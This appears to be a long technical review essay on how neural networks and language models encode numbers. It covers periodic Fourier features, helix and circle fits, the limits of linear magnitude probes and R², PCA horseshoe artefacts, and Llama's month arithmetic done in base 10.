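e(n) = Ar + Bm

The weight A sets how far apart different digits lie, and B sets how far apart numbers with the same digit lie. With A = 1 and B = 0.005, the number 7 is at 7, 17 is at 7.005 and 997 is at 7.495. Each digit has its own short stretch of the line, so a linear classifier can identify every digit.

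With A = 1 and B = 20, 7 is still at 7, but 17 is at 27 and 997 is at 1,987. The group averages still differ, rising from 990 for numbers ending in 0 to 999 for numbers ending in 9. Their variance is unchanged, and so is the total strength at period 10 and its overtones. But the groups now interleave, with the last digit running from 0 to 9 a hundred times along the line.

A linear classifier with ten categories can divide a line into at most ten intervals and assign one digit to each. Within an interval, it gets one number right in every complete run of last digits from 0 to 9. It can gain at most nine more correct answers where the intervals meet, so it can classify at most 109 of 1,000 numbers correctly, or 10.9 per cent.

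However, this example wouldn't produce a visible peak, because the positions also climb steadily with n, which adds strength at every period. With A = 1 and B = 20, the spectrum has a dip at period 10, where the strength is about a quarter of that at periods just above and below.

A real peak in the spectrum can mislead when the positions are noisy. If each number's position is its units digit plus random noise with a standard deviation of 20, the noise spreads evenly over all periods, and the peak at period 10 is typically about seven times as high as its surroundings. Yet the best linear classifier would get only about 12 per cent of the digits right. The spectrum pools a thousand numbers, so it can reveal a difference between numbers with different units digits that is far too small to identify the digit of any one number.

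The trained LSTM had a visible peak at period 10, stronger than the transformer's, but its digits were not separable. Along the direction that best separates the digits, its ratio of between-group to within-group variance was about a hundred times smaller than the transformer's.

Fu and colleagues conclude that inferring modular structure from a spectrum is unreliable, and they name Nanda and colleagues' study of modular addition as one that did this. The criticism of the method is fair, but it hardly affects the study's main result, which also rests on removing the frequencies and measuring how much worse the model performs. Many larger language models also separate digits very well. In eight pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B, κ was at least 98 for mod 2, 5 and 10. The LSTM therefore shows that spectra can mislead, but it is not evidence that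 the helix in larger models is an illusion.

### What the training text contributes

Fu and colleagues trained the same transformer on altered versions of the data to find which features of the text lead a network to separate the digits.

| Change to the training data | κ, mod 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers can influence one another | 77.2 |
| Context limited to 64 tokens | 72.0 |
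| No number can influence another | 45.0 |
| Context limited to 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Each number redrawn at random by its overall frequency | Chance |

The Fourier peaks survived all of these changes. Swapping replaced the numbers in each text with a run of numbers from other texts. This kept the usual sequences of numbers but broke their link to the surrounding words. The fall from 85.4 to 28.8 therefore shows that the words around a number carry much of the information about its last digit. The other numbers in a text also carry some of this information, since κ was much lower when each number had only words for context.

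A low score doesn't prove that information is missing, because linear separability depends on how a network arranges the information. The transformer scored 85.4 for mod 10 but only 63.5 for mod 5, although the last digit determines the residue mod 5. Converting the mod 10 classifier's answers to residues mod 5 would give a κ of at least 84. A classifier trained directly on mod 5 does worse because it has to group pairs of digits, such as 2 and 7, which are on opposite sides of a circle with period 10.

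A high score doesn't prove that the network uses the residue either, because separability is also measured with a probe. Fu and colleagues came closest to testing use when they trained two of their transformers further on six-digit and nine-digit addition. The one with separable digits learned much faster than the one trained on randomly redrawn numbers. But the second transformer had seen no meaningful relation between numbers and text, so it could have learned more slowly because it lacked something other than separable digits.

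Networks trained only on addition can learn to add without separable digits. When operands had up to nine digits, the networks learned embeddings that separated residues mod 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When every operand and answer was a single token below 1,000, κ stayed near chance, but one of these networks still learned to add pairs it hadn't seen.

Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models split numbers into tokens. Longer numbers take several tokens of three digits each, so each token of the answer is a sum mod 1,000, while a sum below 1,000 never wraps around. Residues mod 3, 5 and 15 were separable in base 15, but none were in base 16, which the researchers attribute to 16 not being a product of smaller numbers without a common factor. This explanation seems incomplete, because a network could still place the 16 digits on one circle.

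### Four claims about one shape

Kumar and colleagues distinguish four claims that people tend to conflate when they interpret a single probe result. In their example, 23 × 17 = 391, the concept of interest is the answer's last digit, 1. They examine the activation at the equals sign, just before the model answers.

| Claim | Test | Result for the last digit of a product |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | Do the average activations for the ten digits differ more than they do with shuffled labels? | Yes, in all three models |
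| Shaped | Does a named shape fit the activations much better than a smooth curve? | Yes: a ribbon in GPT-J and Llama, a torus in Pythia |
| Owned | Does the shape's lead over the smooth curve grow when related concepts are removed? | No, in all 30 cases with a verdict |
| Causally used | Does removing the shape's directions change the right answer's score by at least 0.5 more than removing random directions? | On average yes in GPT-J and Pythia, no in Llama |

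A case is one combination of model, task, layer, concept and preprocessing. The researchers analysed each activation in three versions: unchanged, without the direction that directly raises the answer's score, and rescaled to a standard length. The 89 per cent that were decodable are a share of the unchanged activations only. The percentages for ownership and use cover all three versions, but only the 1,330 cases in which the researchers could judge ownership.

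In this test, "decodable" means only that the average activations vary by more than chance, not that a probe can identify the digit in a new problem. With thousands of problems, the test can detect differences between averages that are small compared with the scatter, as in the noisy example above. Kumar and colleagues also checked accuracy on new problems, but it didn't affect the verdict.

For the second claim, Kumar and colleagues compared six shapes with a smooth cubic curve. The ribbon, a helix whose radius changes steadily with the value, fitted best in 1,208 of 1,457 cases. The torus, which combines two circles of different periods, fitted best in 230, and an ordinary helix in only two. They describe this as a refinement of earlier work, but their ordinary helix has one circle, so they didn't test the original proposal, the four-circle helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark reported. The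 torus may fit well partly because it has an extra period.

### What ownership means

The third claim is the most original of the four and the hardest to interpret. A shape found for the last digit of 23 × 17 could belong instead to the product of the units digits, 3 × 7 = 21, which determines that digit. Kumar and colleagues therefore listed related concepts in advance, which for the last digit were the two operands, their units digits, the product of those digits and the carry. They removed the directions of all these concepts from the activations and fitted the shape again. If it now outperformed the smooth curve by a wider margin than before, they called the shape "owned", and otherwise "inherited". By this rule, 81 per cent of shapes were inherited.

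The rule is strict, because a shape can keep its form after the removal and still count as inherited. Suppose the removal halved every distance in the shape without changing its form. The method keeps the noise at its earlier level, so the data's support for the shape would fall to about a quarter of its earlier value. The shape would then count as inherited even if the data still supported it more than any alternative.

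For the last digit of a product, the result also follows almost directly from the arithmetic. A product of two digits ends in 1 only if it is 1, 21 or 81, so the average activation for answers ending in 1 is a mixture of the averages for those three products. Removing the directions that distinguish the products also removes those that distinguish the last digits. Kumar and colleagues expected this result. None of the 217 shapes for answer digits and carries belonged to those concepts, compared with 23 per cent of the shapes for other concepts.

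The verdict could also be wrong in the other direction, if the list leaves out the concept that a shape belongs to. The 81 per cent is therefore best taken as a measure of how much concepts overlap in these activations, not as the share of concepts for which the models lack separate codes.

Some shapes do pass, including GPT-J's shape for the sum of the tens digits in an addition, which for 47 + 38 is 4 + 3 = 7. At layer 20, removing the directions for the two tens digits took away 70 per cent of the variance, but the ribbon's lead over the smooth curve almost doubled. Removing the ribbon's own directions lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 35.5 percentage points. The model evidently has a code for this sum beyond its codes for the two digits, and its answers depend on that code.

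### Shapes that affect the answer

Inherited shapes affected the output in 42 per cent of cases and owned shapes in 41 per cent, so a model can use a shape even if it is inherited. For example, if the model calculates 23 × 17 using 3 × 7 = 21, removing a shape that the last digit inherits from the 21 should damage the answer.

The depth at which directions were removed made a larger difference. For the main concepts, removing a shape's directions at layer 4 changed accuracy by less than two percentage points in every model and task. When GPT-J did addition, removing them at layer 14 lowered accuracy by 39 points on average. The effect at layer 4 may be small partly because GPT-J's attention heads copy most of the information about the operands to the equals sign in layers 9 to 14, so layers after layer 4 could replace what the experimenters had removed.

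Across all 1,330 cases, removing the shapes lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 points, while removing all the directions the probe had found lowered it by 12.6. The shapes account for much of the effect but not all of it, and they take up at most five dimensions, compared with a median of nine for the probes' directions. The random directions used for comparison contain very little of an activation's variance, so the test doesn't show that a shape matters more than other directions in which the activations vary as much.

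The 46 of 1,330 cases that passed all four tests correspond to 26 distinct combinations of model, task, layer and concept, because each activation appears in three versions. Only five of those combinations passed in every version. The count comes from only three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, one prompt wording, and correctly answered problems with one- or two-digit operands. The researchers read and changed activations only at the equals sign, so the results don't cover the helix at the operands' tokens.

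### Adding months in base 10

Weekdays and months are a good test of whether a model computes with a shape, because both the shape and the task are cyclic. Engels and colleagues showed that moving a weekday's activation to another point on its circle changes a model's answer. A model could plausibly answer "six months after August" by moving six steps around a circle of twelve months.

Feucht and colleagues tested this idea in Llama 3.1 8B, using months, weekdays and times on a 24-hour clock. When the offset was at most one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82 per cent of the month questions, 92 per cent of the weekday questions and 97 per cent of the time questions. Most mistakes occurred when the answer passed the end of the cycle, as in two months after December. Llama did poorly when they asked it directly for sums mod 7, 12 or 24.

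To find where the model combines the month with the number of months, they searched for small subspaces where they could change one part of the question. For example, they took the activation from "six months after October" and copied the part that represents October into "two months after April". If the subspace was right, Llama should answer December. At the last token, just before the neurons of layer 18, these swaps worked more than 95 per cent of the time for both the month and the number of months. Just after those neurons, the success rate for the month was about 80 percentage points lower, and swapping the answer itself worked almost every time.

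Probes found a circle of weekdays at the weekday's own token in every layer. But they couldn't reliably find a circle of answers at the last token until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model had combined the two inputs.

The best evidence for what the model computes instead is the swap in which the result of "six months after August" made Llama answer 14 in an ordinary addition. Across all the month questions, such swaps gave the predicted sum in over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were 100 too high. Questions whose sums were 9 and 21 led to different numbers, although both sums mean September and would share a point on a circle with a period of 12. The model must therefore have kept the full sum at this stage and converted it to a month later.

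The opposite swap also worked. Inserting the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months tended to produce February, the month two places after December. Across months, weekdays and hours, such swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40 per cent of the time, and for months they were about as accurate as the model is on ordinary questions. Because the researchers had trained the subspaces on each task separately, successful swaps between tasks are stronger evidence than successful swaps within one. The weekday result is somewhat weaker evidence because they used the results of other experiments to choose how to number the days.

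The calculation still uses circles, but their periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 instead of 7, 12 or 24. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these periods on ordinary addition and used them to steer answers about months. In "four months after March", for example, the sum is 7, and moving the activation to the position for 6 should change July to June. The steering generally worked when they enlarged the circles.

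Switching off the 28 neurons in layer 18 that write to these circles reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86 per cent. The neurons that mattered for months and weekdays were all among the same 28.

Some of these neurons use Llama's gating to multiply their inputs, the step that was hard to find in GPT-J. On cyclic questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons had one weighted sum that responded to the starting point and another that responded to the number of steps. For example, one neuron combined a signal for hours that are multiples of five with a signal for step counts that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by five. In ordinary addition, both sums responded to both numbers, so their roles were less clearly separated.

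Two neurons handle odd and even sums. Switching off just these two moved probability from the right month towards its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. This is direct evidence that the model uses the period-2 feature to help tell the right month from the adjacent ones.

These results are compatible with Engels and colleagues' experiment, which changed the weekday at its own token in early layers, before the addition. That experiment shows that later layers read the day from the circle, but not whether the model then moves round the circle or converts the day to a number. In Llama, Feucht and colleagues' experiments favour conversion. The circle helps the model identify the day named in the question, and the addition takes place in another code.

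A circle of months can also form without any arithmetic. Fu and colleagues note that Karkada and colleagues found similar curves for months in word2vec and traced them to regularities in which words occur near each other, the only information word2vec learns from. Neighbouring months share more contexts than distant ones do, which may be enough to arrange them in a ring.

Feucht and colleagues' account covers one model and only questions that count forwards. It also doesn't explain how Llama converts a sum into a month, such as 14 into February or, for "twenty months after October", 30 into June. That step seems to cause many of the errors. When the researchers moved the results of month questions that Llama had answered incorrectly into ordinary additions, the correct sum appeared 63 per cent of the time.

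### Correct digits behind wrong answers

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, found a similar gap between what a model represents and what it outputs. They had Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters that writes one digit at a time, add sets of three ten-digit numbers. A linear probe on the final layer's activation identified the correct digit in 95 per cent of a balanced set of cases. The model got 86 per cent of digits right, but on a different mix of cases, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

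A correction experiment is a fairer measure of how much usable information remains. The correct digit depends on its column's total and on the carry from the columns to its right. The researchers used probes to read both from the activation, and replaced the model's digit when it was inconsistent with these readings. This raised accuracy from 86.3 to 89.6 per cent. A separate comparison showed that the probe's reading of the carry was less reliable than its reading of the column total. Accuracy was 96.0 per cent with the probe's column total and the true carry, but 90.5 per cent with the true column total and the probe's carry.

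Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the carry on a continuous scale and then rounds it down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the value carried into the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to 1. A small error in the estimate changes the carry only when the value is close to a whole number. The model's errors did cluster there, and the best fit gave the estimate a standard deviation of about 0.05. With that much noise, a value of 0.98 would wrongly round to 1 about a third of the time, while 1.51 would almost never round incorrectly.

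The activations at this stage form ten clusters, one for each digit the model could write next. Smaller groups within each cluster correspond to different carries. Moving an activation from one group towards the next changed the digit, and activations that were already between two groups didn't have to be moved as far. But the experiment moved activations in the final layer, where only a rescaling and the output matrix remain, so moving one towards another digit's cluster changes the answer almost by construction. The result is therefore only weak evidence of how the model calculated the sum.

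Wen and colleagues also report that the clusters for 0 and 9 are far apart, so the ten digits don't form a closed ring. They suggest that this gap prevents the model from confusing 9 with 0. The evidence for the gap comes largely from a two-dimensional map made with UMAP, a method that can distort long distances. The suggestion also fits poorly with their account of carries. If a column adds up to 9 and the model misses a carry of 1, it writes 9 instead of 0. Under the noise model, this mistake is as likely as any other missed carry. If the gap protects the model, the mistake should be rarer than missed carries in columns with other sums.

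## What a linear magnitude probe reports on each code

Much of the evidence about number codes in language models comes from linear probes, whose scores are easy to misread. For an idealized code, we can calculate the score from the formula alone. We regress n on the coordinates that the code assigns to each whole number from 0 to 99, using each number once. The coordinates contain no noise, so any R² below 1 is due to the shape of the code.

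### Circles

A circle with period T gives the regression a cosine and a sine of n. If T divides 100, the circle makes k = 100/T turns over the range. For k below 50, it explains this much of the variance in n:

1 / (2 sin²(πk/100))

For k = 50, the sine is zero at every whole number, and the circle explains a variance of 0.25. The formula comes from the Fourier transform of the sequence 0, 1, 2, ..., 99. Waves that make different whole numbers of turns are uncorrelated, so the variances explained by several circles add up. For all k from 1 to 50, the sum is 833.25, the total variance of the numbers from 0 to 99.

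The circles with periods 10, 5 and 2 explain 5.24, 1.45 and 0.25 of the variance in magnitude. Their total is 6.93 out of 833.25, which gives an R² of 0.008. Together these circles determine the last digit of every number, and a linear classifier could read it without error. But the magnitude probe's estimates for all 100 numbers lie between 46 and 53.

A circle with period 100 explains another 506.8 of the variance, which raises R² to 0.62. On this circle, 99 is as close to 0 as 1 is, even though the R² looks like that of a rough number line. From this circle alone, the probe estimates 48.5 for 0, 17.7 for 25, 50.5 for 50, 81.3 for 75 and 50.5 for 99. The estimates rise with the number only over the middle half of the range.

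The score also depends on the range of numbers tested. If the numbers run only from 0 to 50, the same circle gives an R² of 0.98, because the points cover only half the circle and their position along the diameter joining its ends changes steadily with the number.

| Code | Numbers | Distinct positions | R² for n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles, T = 2, 5 and 10 | 0–99 | 10 | 0.008 |
| Circle, T = 100 | 0–99 | 100 | 0.61 |
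| Circles, T = 2, 5, 10 and 100 | 0–99 | 100 | 0.62 |
| Circle, T = 100 | 0–50 | 51 | 0.98 |
| Tens digit only, on a line | 0–99 | 10 | 0.99 |
| ln n, on a line | 1–99 | 99 | 0.80 |
| Any linear term, with or without circles | 0–99 | 100 | 1 |

Three networks that Nanda and colleagues trained to add mod 113 do the task in the same way, and their scores differ only because training happened to settle on different frequencies. With 113 in place of 100, the total variance is 1,064. R² is 0.006 for the main network's five frequencies, 0.16 for a second network that used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and 0.002 for a third that used 40, 44 and 53.

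R² also counts large errors more heavily than small ones, so it favours a code for the leading digit over a code for the last. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, use a measure without this preference. They define the sensitivity of activity r to a feature s as the information that r carries about s, divided by the total information in s:

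sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

With 100 equally likely numbers, H(s) is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Codes for the units digit and the tens digit each carry half of that, 3.32 bits, so both have a sensitivity of 0.5. But a magnitude probe scores 0.008 on the units circles and 0.99 on the line of tens.

Pohl and colleagues point out that a decoder gives only a lower bound on sensitivity to a feature, because it misses any relation it isn't flexible enough to fit. In their example, a neuron's response is a U-shaped function of the feature. The response carries a lot of information about the feature but has zero correlation with it. A low R² for magnitude is therefore poor evidence that a network lacks a number code.

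### A linear term of any size

Adding a linear term cn to any set of circles raises R² to 1, however small c is. The regression gives the circles a weight of zero and multiplies the linear coordinate by 1/c. At c = 0.001, the numbers from 0 to 99 span only 0.099 units along the axis of a helix whose circle is 2 units wide, yet the probe recovers every number exactly.

When the linear coordinate is noisy, the probe's R² depends on c. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, reading n from this coordinate alone gives an R² of 0.995 at c = 0.05, 0.89 at c = 0.01 and 0.08 at c = 0.001. The R² depends on the size of the linear term relative to the noise, not relative to the rest of the code. On a helix with one circle of radius 1 and c = 0.01, the linear term accounts for only 8 per cent of the variance of the 100 points, and the circle for the other 92 per cent. A study that reported only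 the R² of 0.89 would give the impression that the code is a number line.

Running the regression the other way avoids this mistake. A model that predicts the activation from n would explain about 8 per cent of the variance between the points. Pohl and colleagues call the corresponding property specificity, the share of the activity's variability that the feature explains:

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

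Activity can have high sensitivity to a number but low specificity, as when only a few directions out of thousands track it precisely. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix fit predicted activity from the number, so the circular components counted toward the fit.

### Linear fits to a logarithmic code

A straight line fits ln n well over the numbers 1 to 9, with an R² of 0.91. This is 15.05²/(60 × 4.14), where 15.05 is the sum of the products of the deviations of n and ln n from their means, and 60 and 4.14 are the sums of their squared deviations. Over 1 to 5, the range used in many monkey experiments, R² is 0.95.

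Testing a wider range of numbers makes it easier to tell a logarithmic code from an evenly spaced one, but only somewhat. For a linear probe on a logarithmic code, R² is 0.80 over 1 to 99 and stays at or above 0.75 however far the range extends, provided that every whole number appears equally often. A probe that explains 90 per cent of the variance in small numbers is compatible with an evenly spaced scale, a logarithmic one or anything in between.

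The probe's errors are more informative than its R². Over 1 to 9, the best linear fit to a logarithmic code gives −0.2 for 1, 4.9 for 4 and 7.8 for 9, which is too low at both ends and too high in the middle. An evenly spaced code with noise would not produce this pattern, so a plot of errors against the number can reveal compression that R² does not show.

Even this check works only if the logarithmic code lies along a straight line. If units are instead tuned to different numbers on a logarithmic scale, a weighted sum of their outputs can rise almost evenly with n. A linear probe's outputs would then be nearly evenly spaced even though the code is compressed, because the probe's weights undo the compression.

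### More dimensions than numbers

A regression with p directions and a constant can fit any p + 1 points exactly, unless the points lie in fewer than p dimensions. Cacioli's probe used 4,096 coordinates to fit 26 numbers perfectly. It would have fitted just as well if Cacioli had assigned the numbers to the activations in random order.

Chance raises the score even when there are fewer directions than numbers. If p directions contain only noise, the average R² on N numbers is p/(N − 1), so 50 random directions would explain 51 per cent of the variance in 100 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark's linear fit to 50 principal components of GPT-J reached a much higher R² of 0.997. Those components clearly encode the number, but the score doesn't show that they encode it along a line. By the formula for circles, the 25 slowest waves, which also fill 50 dimensions, reach an R² of 0.98 with no linear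 term.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show an example of overfitting. They predicted the numerical value of historical years from the leading principal components of word embeddings trained on Wikipedia. At first, each added component made the estimates more precise. When the number of components reached the number of years in the training set, the training error quickly vanished and the error on other years peaked.

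Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, measure how much a probe can learn without relying on the code's structure. The experimenter gives every number an arbitrary but fixed target, such as 63 for 7 and 12 for 8, and trains the same type of probe to predict it. A probe that does as well on the arbitrary targets as on the real ones can memorize them, so its success is weak evidence that the activations encode magnitude.

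A probe that has memorized its targets can also pass a test on new sentences if they contain the same numbers as the training sentences, so the test needs new numbers. Suppose a network has one unit for each number, active for that number and silent for all others. Every number is equally far from every other, so the code contains no order. A probe still fits n perfectly on the training numbers, but it has no basis for estimating a new number, because that number's unit was silent throughout the probe's training.

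Held-out numbers are an easy test for a probe if their neighbours were in the training set. A probe trained on 46 and 48 can place 47 between them on any smooth code, whether that code is a line, a circle or a tangled curve. Leaving out a whole block, such as 40 to 49, is a harder test because the probe needs a rule that extends across the gap.

Control tasks protect against false positives, but a low probe score may be a false negative. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, studied probes for social bias in six open language models. They describe an auditor whose gender probe separates the classes perfectly when every sentence mentions gender. On a corpus where about seven in ten sentences don't mention it, the probe scores 0.70, with chance at 0.50. On 100 sentences with even fewer mentions, it scores 0.55, which the auditor can't distinguish from guessing. The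 model is the same in all three tests, so the last score shows that the test was too weak, not that the model lacks the information.

Hai and Li also prove that curvature limits linear probes. A linear probe uses straight-line distances, or chords, rather than distances along the curve. On a circle of radius 1, two points are at most 2 units apart in a straight line, however many numbers lie between them. With enough noise, a linear probe can therefore fail to separate numbers that a probe following the curve could separate.

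### Waves that come from smooth data

A circle or a rippling curve in a plot of principal components needn't reflect a cyclic variable. In a 2023 paper on phantom oscillations, Shinn applied PCA to signals that are smooth in time or space, or that are shifted copies of one another, and obtained components that oscillate. In a commentary on this result, *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) add that quite different datasets can have the same principal components, such as a dinosaur drawn with a single line and a cloud of random points.

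PCA produces waves because it finds patterns that keep their shape when averaged using the similarities between activations as weights. Suppose the similarity between the activations for two numbers depends only on how far apart the numbers are. In a table of all the similarities, each row is then the row above it shifted by one place. If the range is a closed cycle, like the months, averaging a wave with these weights gives the same wave at a different height. If the range has two ends, like the numbers from 0 to 99, the waves change slightly. The first component is roughly half a wave, which rises steadily, and the second is roughly a full wave, which falls and rises again. Plotted against each other, they make an arch.

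Even a random walk would give an experimenter an excellent "magnitude direction" and a curved path around it. If a point takes 100 steps, each in a random direction in a space of many thousand dimensions, the walk has no preferred direction and nothing repeats. In a long walk of this kind, the first principal component explains 6/π², or 61 per cent, of the variance, a figure that also appears in a comment on the forum post *the purposeful drunkard*. The second explains 15 per cent and the third 7 per cent. The first component is half a cosine wave, and it explains 98.6 per cent of the variance in the step number.

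Statisticians have known the arch for decades as the horseshoe effect. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, explain an example from the 2005 votes of the United States House of Representatives. For the 401 members who had voted on at least 90 per cent of 669 roll calls, they used how often each pair disagreed as the distance between them. They then reduced the influence of differences among distant pairs and made a map from the transformed distances. The map showed two horseshoes, one for each party.

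To find the cause, Diaconis and colleagues modelled legislators evenly spaced along a single left–right line. The method recovers the straight line when all the distances are exact, but bends it into a horseshoe when only the short distances are reliable. The bend comes from the treatment of long distances, but the order of the legislators along it is real. In this model, the first axis of the map explains about 97 per cent of the variance in their true positions, so the bend would hardly affect a linear probe's fit.

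For language models, the smoothness can come from the text. Karkada and colleagues start from word2vec and similar methods. Earlier work had shown that the principal components of the word vectors these methods learn are the main patterns in a table of how often words occur near each other, adjusted for how common each word is. In Wikipedia, how often two months occur together depends mostly on the time between them. The argument above then predicts that months form a circle and that historical years, a sequence with two ends, form an open curve with ripples. Karkada and colleagues derived these curves mathematically and found close matches in word embeddings and in the activations of a large language model.

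Their formula also shows that smoothness alone can't explain GPT-J's peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. If similarity falls off exponentially with distance, the strength of each wave falls steadily as its frequency rises, so the spectrum has no such peaks. They need another source that depends on a number's last digit. That source can be how often each number appears in text, since Fu and colleagues found the same peaks there.

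The period-100 circle is more suspect, because 100 is also the length of the range that Kantamneni and Tegmark tested. Similarly, the helix that Todd and colleagues matched to Llama's character counts has a period of 155, for a range of 150. Testing the numbers from 0 to 199 would help to separate the explanations, because a decimal code should keep its period of 100, whereas a wave that comes only from smoothness should stretch to fit the new range. Llama sometimes answers 114 instead of 14, which is some evidence for the decimal explanation, at least in that model, because smoothness doesn't easily explain an error of exactly 100.

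### From a shape to a representation

A claim such as "this model represents numbers on a helix" compresses several steps into one sentence:

1. The activations for different numbers form a certain shape.
2. The shape belongs to the system's activity and doesn't come from the choice of numbers or the method of analysis.
3. The activity varies with the number itself and not with something correlated with it.
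4. Later stages of processing use this activity to get information about the number.
5. They depend on the shape in particular, and would work differently if the same information had another shape.

The first two are claims about measurement, and most of the calculations above concern them. A further problem, Pohl and colleagues note, is that researchers usually average the responses to each stimulus before comparing distances. This removes the variability that the stimulus doesn't explain, so the resulting geometry reflects specificity poorly. The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, is a curve of averages.

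For the third step, Pohl and colleagues use conditional versions of their measures. Their example is a neural response that might represent the ripeness of an apple. If all the red apples in an experiment are ripe and all the green ones aren't, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. To tell the two apart, one can hold colour fixed and test whether the response still carries information about ripeness. Nieder and his colleagues did this for number by equalizing the area or density of the dots. In language models, the variables to hold fixed include the number of digits, the number's frequency in text and, for the last digit of a product, the product of the factors' last digits.

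The complementary test is for invariance, which is perfect if the other feature explains nothing about the activity once the number is known:

invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s)

Here n is the other feature, such as the number's format. Failing this test is hard to interpret, because a brain may represent the same feature separately in different perceptual systems. Cacioli found such a failure in Llama and Mistral with times and lengths. Activations for the same quantity in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, were less similar than activations for different quantities in the same unit.

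The fourth step needs an experiment that changes the neural activity. Pohl and colleagues call the property being tested functionality and argue that it is causal, so correlations cannot establish it. Two neural signals may both predict an animal's choice because both depend on the stimulus, even if only one influences the choice. Their model case is a 1990 experiment in which Salzman and colleagues electrically stimulated neurons that respond most to one direction of motion. The monkeys' reports of motion shifted towards that direction. The equivalent for number would be to stimulate neurons that respond most to 4 and see whether a monkey shown three dots accepts four as a match. The recordings of number neurons described earlier include no such test.

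These criteria are not specific to number, since *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) applies the same four to the disputed claim that brains represent uncertainty. Pohl and colleagues present their version as a description of what neuroscientists already look for, rather than a standard that must be met, and they don't rank the criteria. None of the four criteria concerns shape, so activity could meet all of them whether it forms a circle or a scattered cloud.

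Cacioli's results suggest that a model can represent magnitudes on a logarithmic scale and still fail to compare them correctly. Distances between durations, and between lengths, fitted a logarithmic scale about as well as distances between numbers did. But when Llama and Mistral had to choose the longer of two durations or lengths, they were right 47 to 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Cacioli concludes that the models have the geometry without the competence to use it. This is premature, because the questions mixed units and the models may have failed at converting them. Cacioli planned a follow-up with a single unit but didn't run it. Similarly, the base version of Llama 3 8B scored 50 per cent on the number comparison because it couldn't follow the instruction, although its geometry for numbers was as clear as that of the instruction-tuned version.

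The fifth step is the hardest, and most studies don't attempt it. Patching in a fitted helix shows that the information on the helix is enough to affect the answer, but not that the model needs a helix, because any fit that placed each number close to its original activation would work as well. Better evidence comes from testing predictions that hold only if the model uses that particular shape. Modular addition networks come closest to providing this evidence, because their weights, their neurons and the effects of removing frequencies all fit a calculation on circles, although researchers still disagree about its intermediate steps.

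### The case for shape as evidence

Despite these objections, the shape of a code is informative. A network could give each number an arbitrary vector. In a space with thousands of dimensions, such vectors are all about equally far apart and form no curve. A network that places 47 between 46 and 48 therefore encodes some information about which numbers are close to each other. The horseshoe in the House of Representatives also shows the correct order, even though its distances are misleading.

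Karkada and colleagues give the best evidence that such an order can be robust. They removed every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia statistics and recomputed the word vectors, with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left out "May", which is also a verb.) Other words made up for the missing data, since "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" and "hurricane" occur more often near "August". A handful of these seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not enough.

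In their explanation, the time of year is a hidden variable that affects many words at once, so deleting the 144 entries for pairs of months from the co-occurrence table hardly changes the main components. The circle therefore reflects a real regularity in the world that the text describes, and is not an artefact of PCA. PCA only makes that regularity appear as sine waves.

There is also reason to expect a code's shape to matter for computation. Pohl and colleagues describe two ways to regard a decoder: as a statistical tool for estimating information, or as a model of how the rest of the brain reads the activity. On the second view, researchers use only linear decoders because a single downstream neuron can compute a weighted sum. The distances between activations then determine which distinctions such a neuron can make easily and which ones noise will blur. From a circular code with period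 10, the neuron can easily read the units digit but cannot read the size of the number, whatever its weights. Shape therefore limits what information the next stage can read, but does not determine which of that information it uses.

A set of photographs shows the limit of this defence. Whitely et al. (2025), in a discussion paper for the Royal Statistical Society, use 72 photographs of a car taken at steps of 5 degrees around a full circle. Each image has 110,592 pixels, so it is a point in a space with that many dimensions. Only the camera angle changes between images, so they must trace a closed loop as the angle goes all the way round. A regression could recover the angle from the images, but we wouldn't conclude that the photographs represent the angle, because nothing uses it.

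A code's shape is therefore good evidence that activity varies in an orderly way with a number, or with something closely tied to it, and it makes some ways of using the number more plausible than others. But the shape does not establish how the number is used. For example, Llama has a circular code for the months but does month addition in base 10.

### Tests that separate the possibilities

A study first needs both runs of consecutive numbers, such as 37 to 58, and numbers of very different sizes. Consecutive numbers show whether last digits matter, which multiples of ten can't show because they all end in zero. A wide range shows whether the scale is compressed. Repeating the analysis on a longer range would then show whether a long period stays fixed or stretches with the range.

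Researchers should fit rival shapes to the same activations, with about the same number of free parameters. Comparing a helix with a polynomial, or a logarithmic scale with a linear one, tests only those pairs. Kumar and colleagues' comparison of six shapes comes closest to a general test, but a fuller one would add the four-circle helix and a helix with a logarithmic axis. Peaked and monotonic tuning in monkey neurons should be compared in the same way.

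Researchers should then test the best-fitting shape on blocks of numbers left out of the fit, and report how well the same procedure does with shuffled numbers. For a magnitude probe, they could publish the estimates along with R². A plot of estimates against true values distinguishes a line from the period-100 circle, because the circle's estimates reverse direction at 25 and 75.

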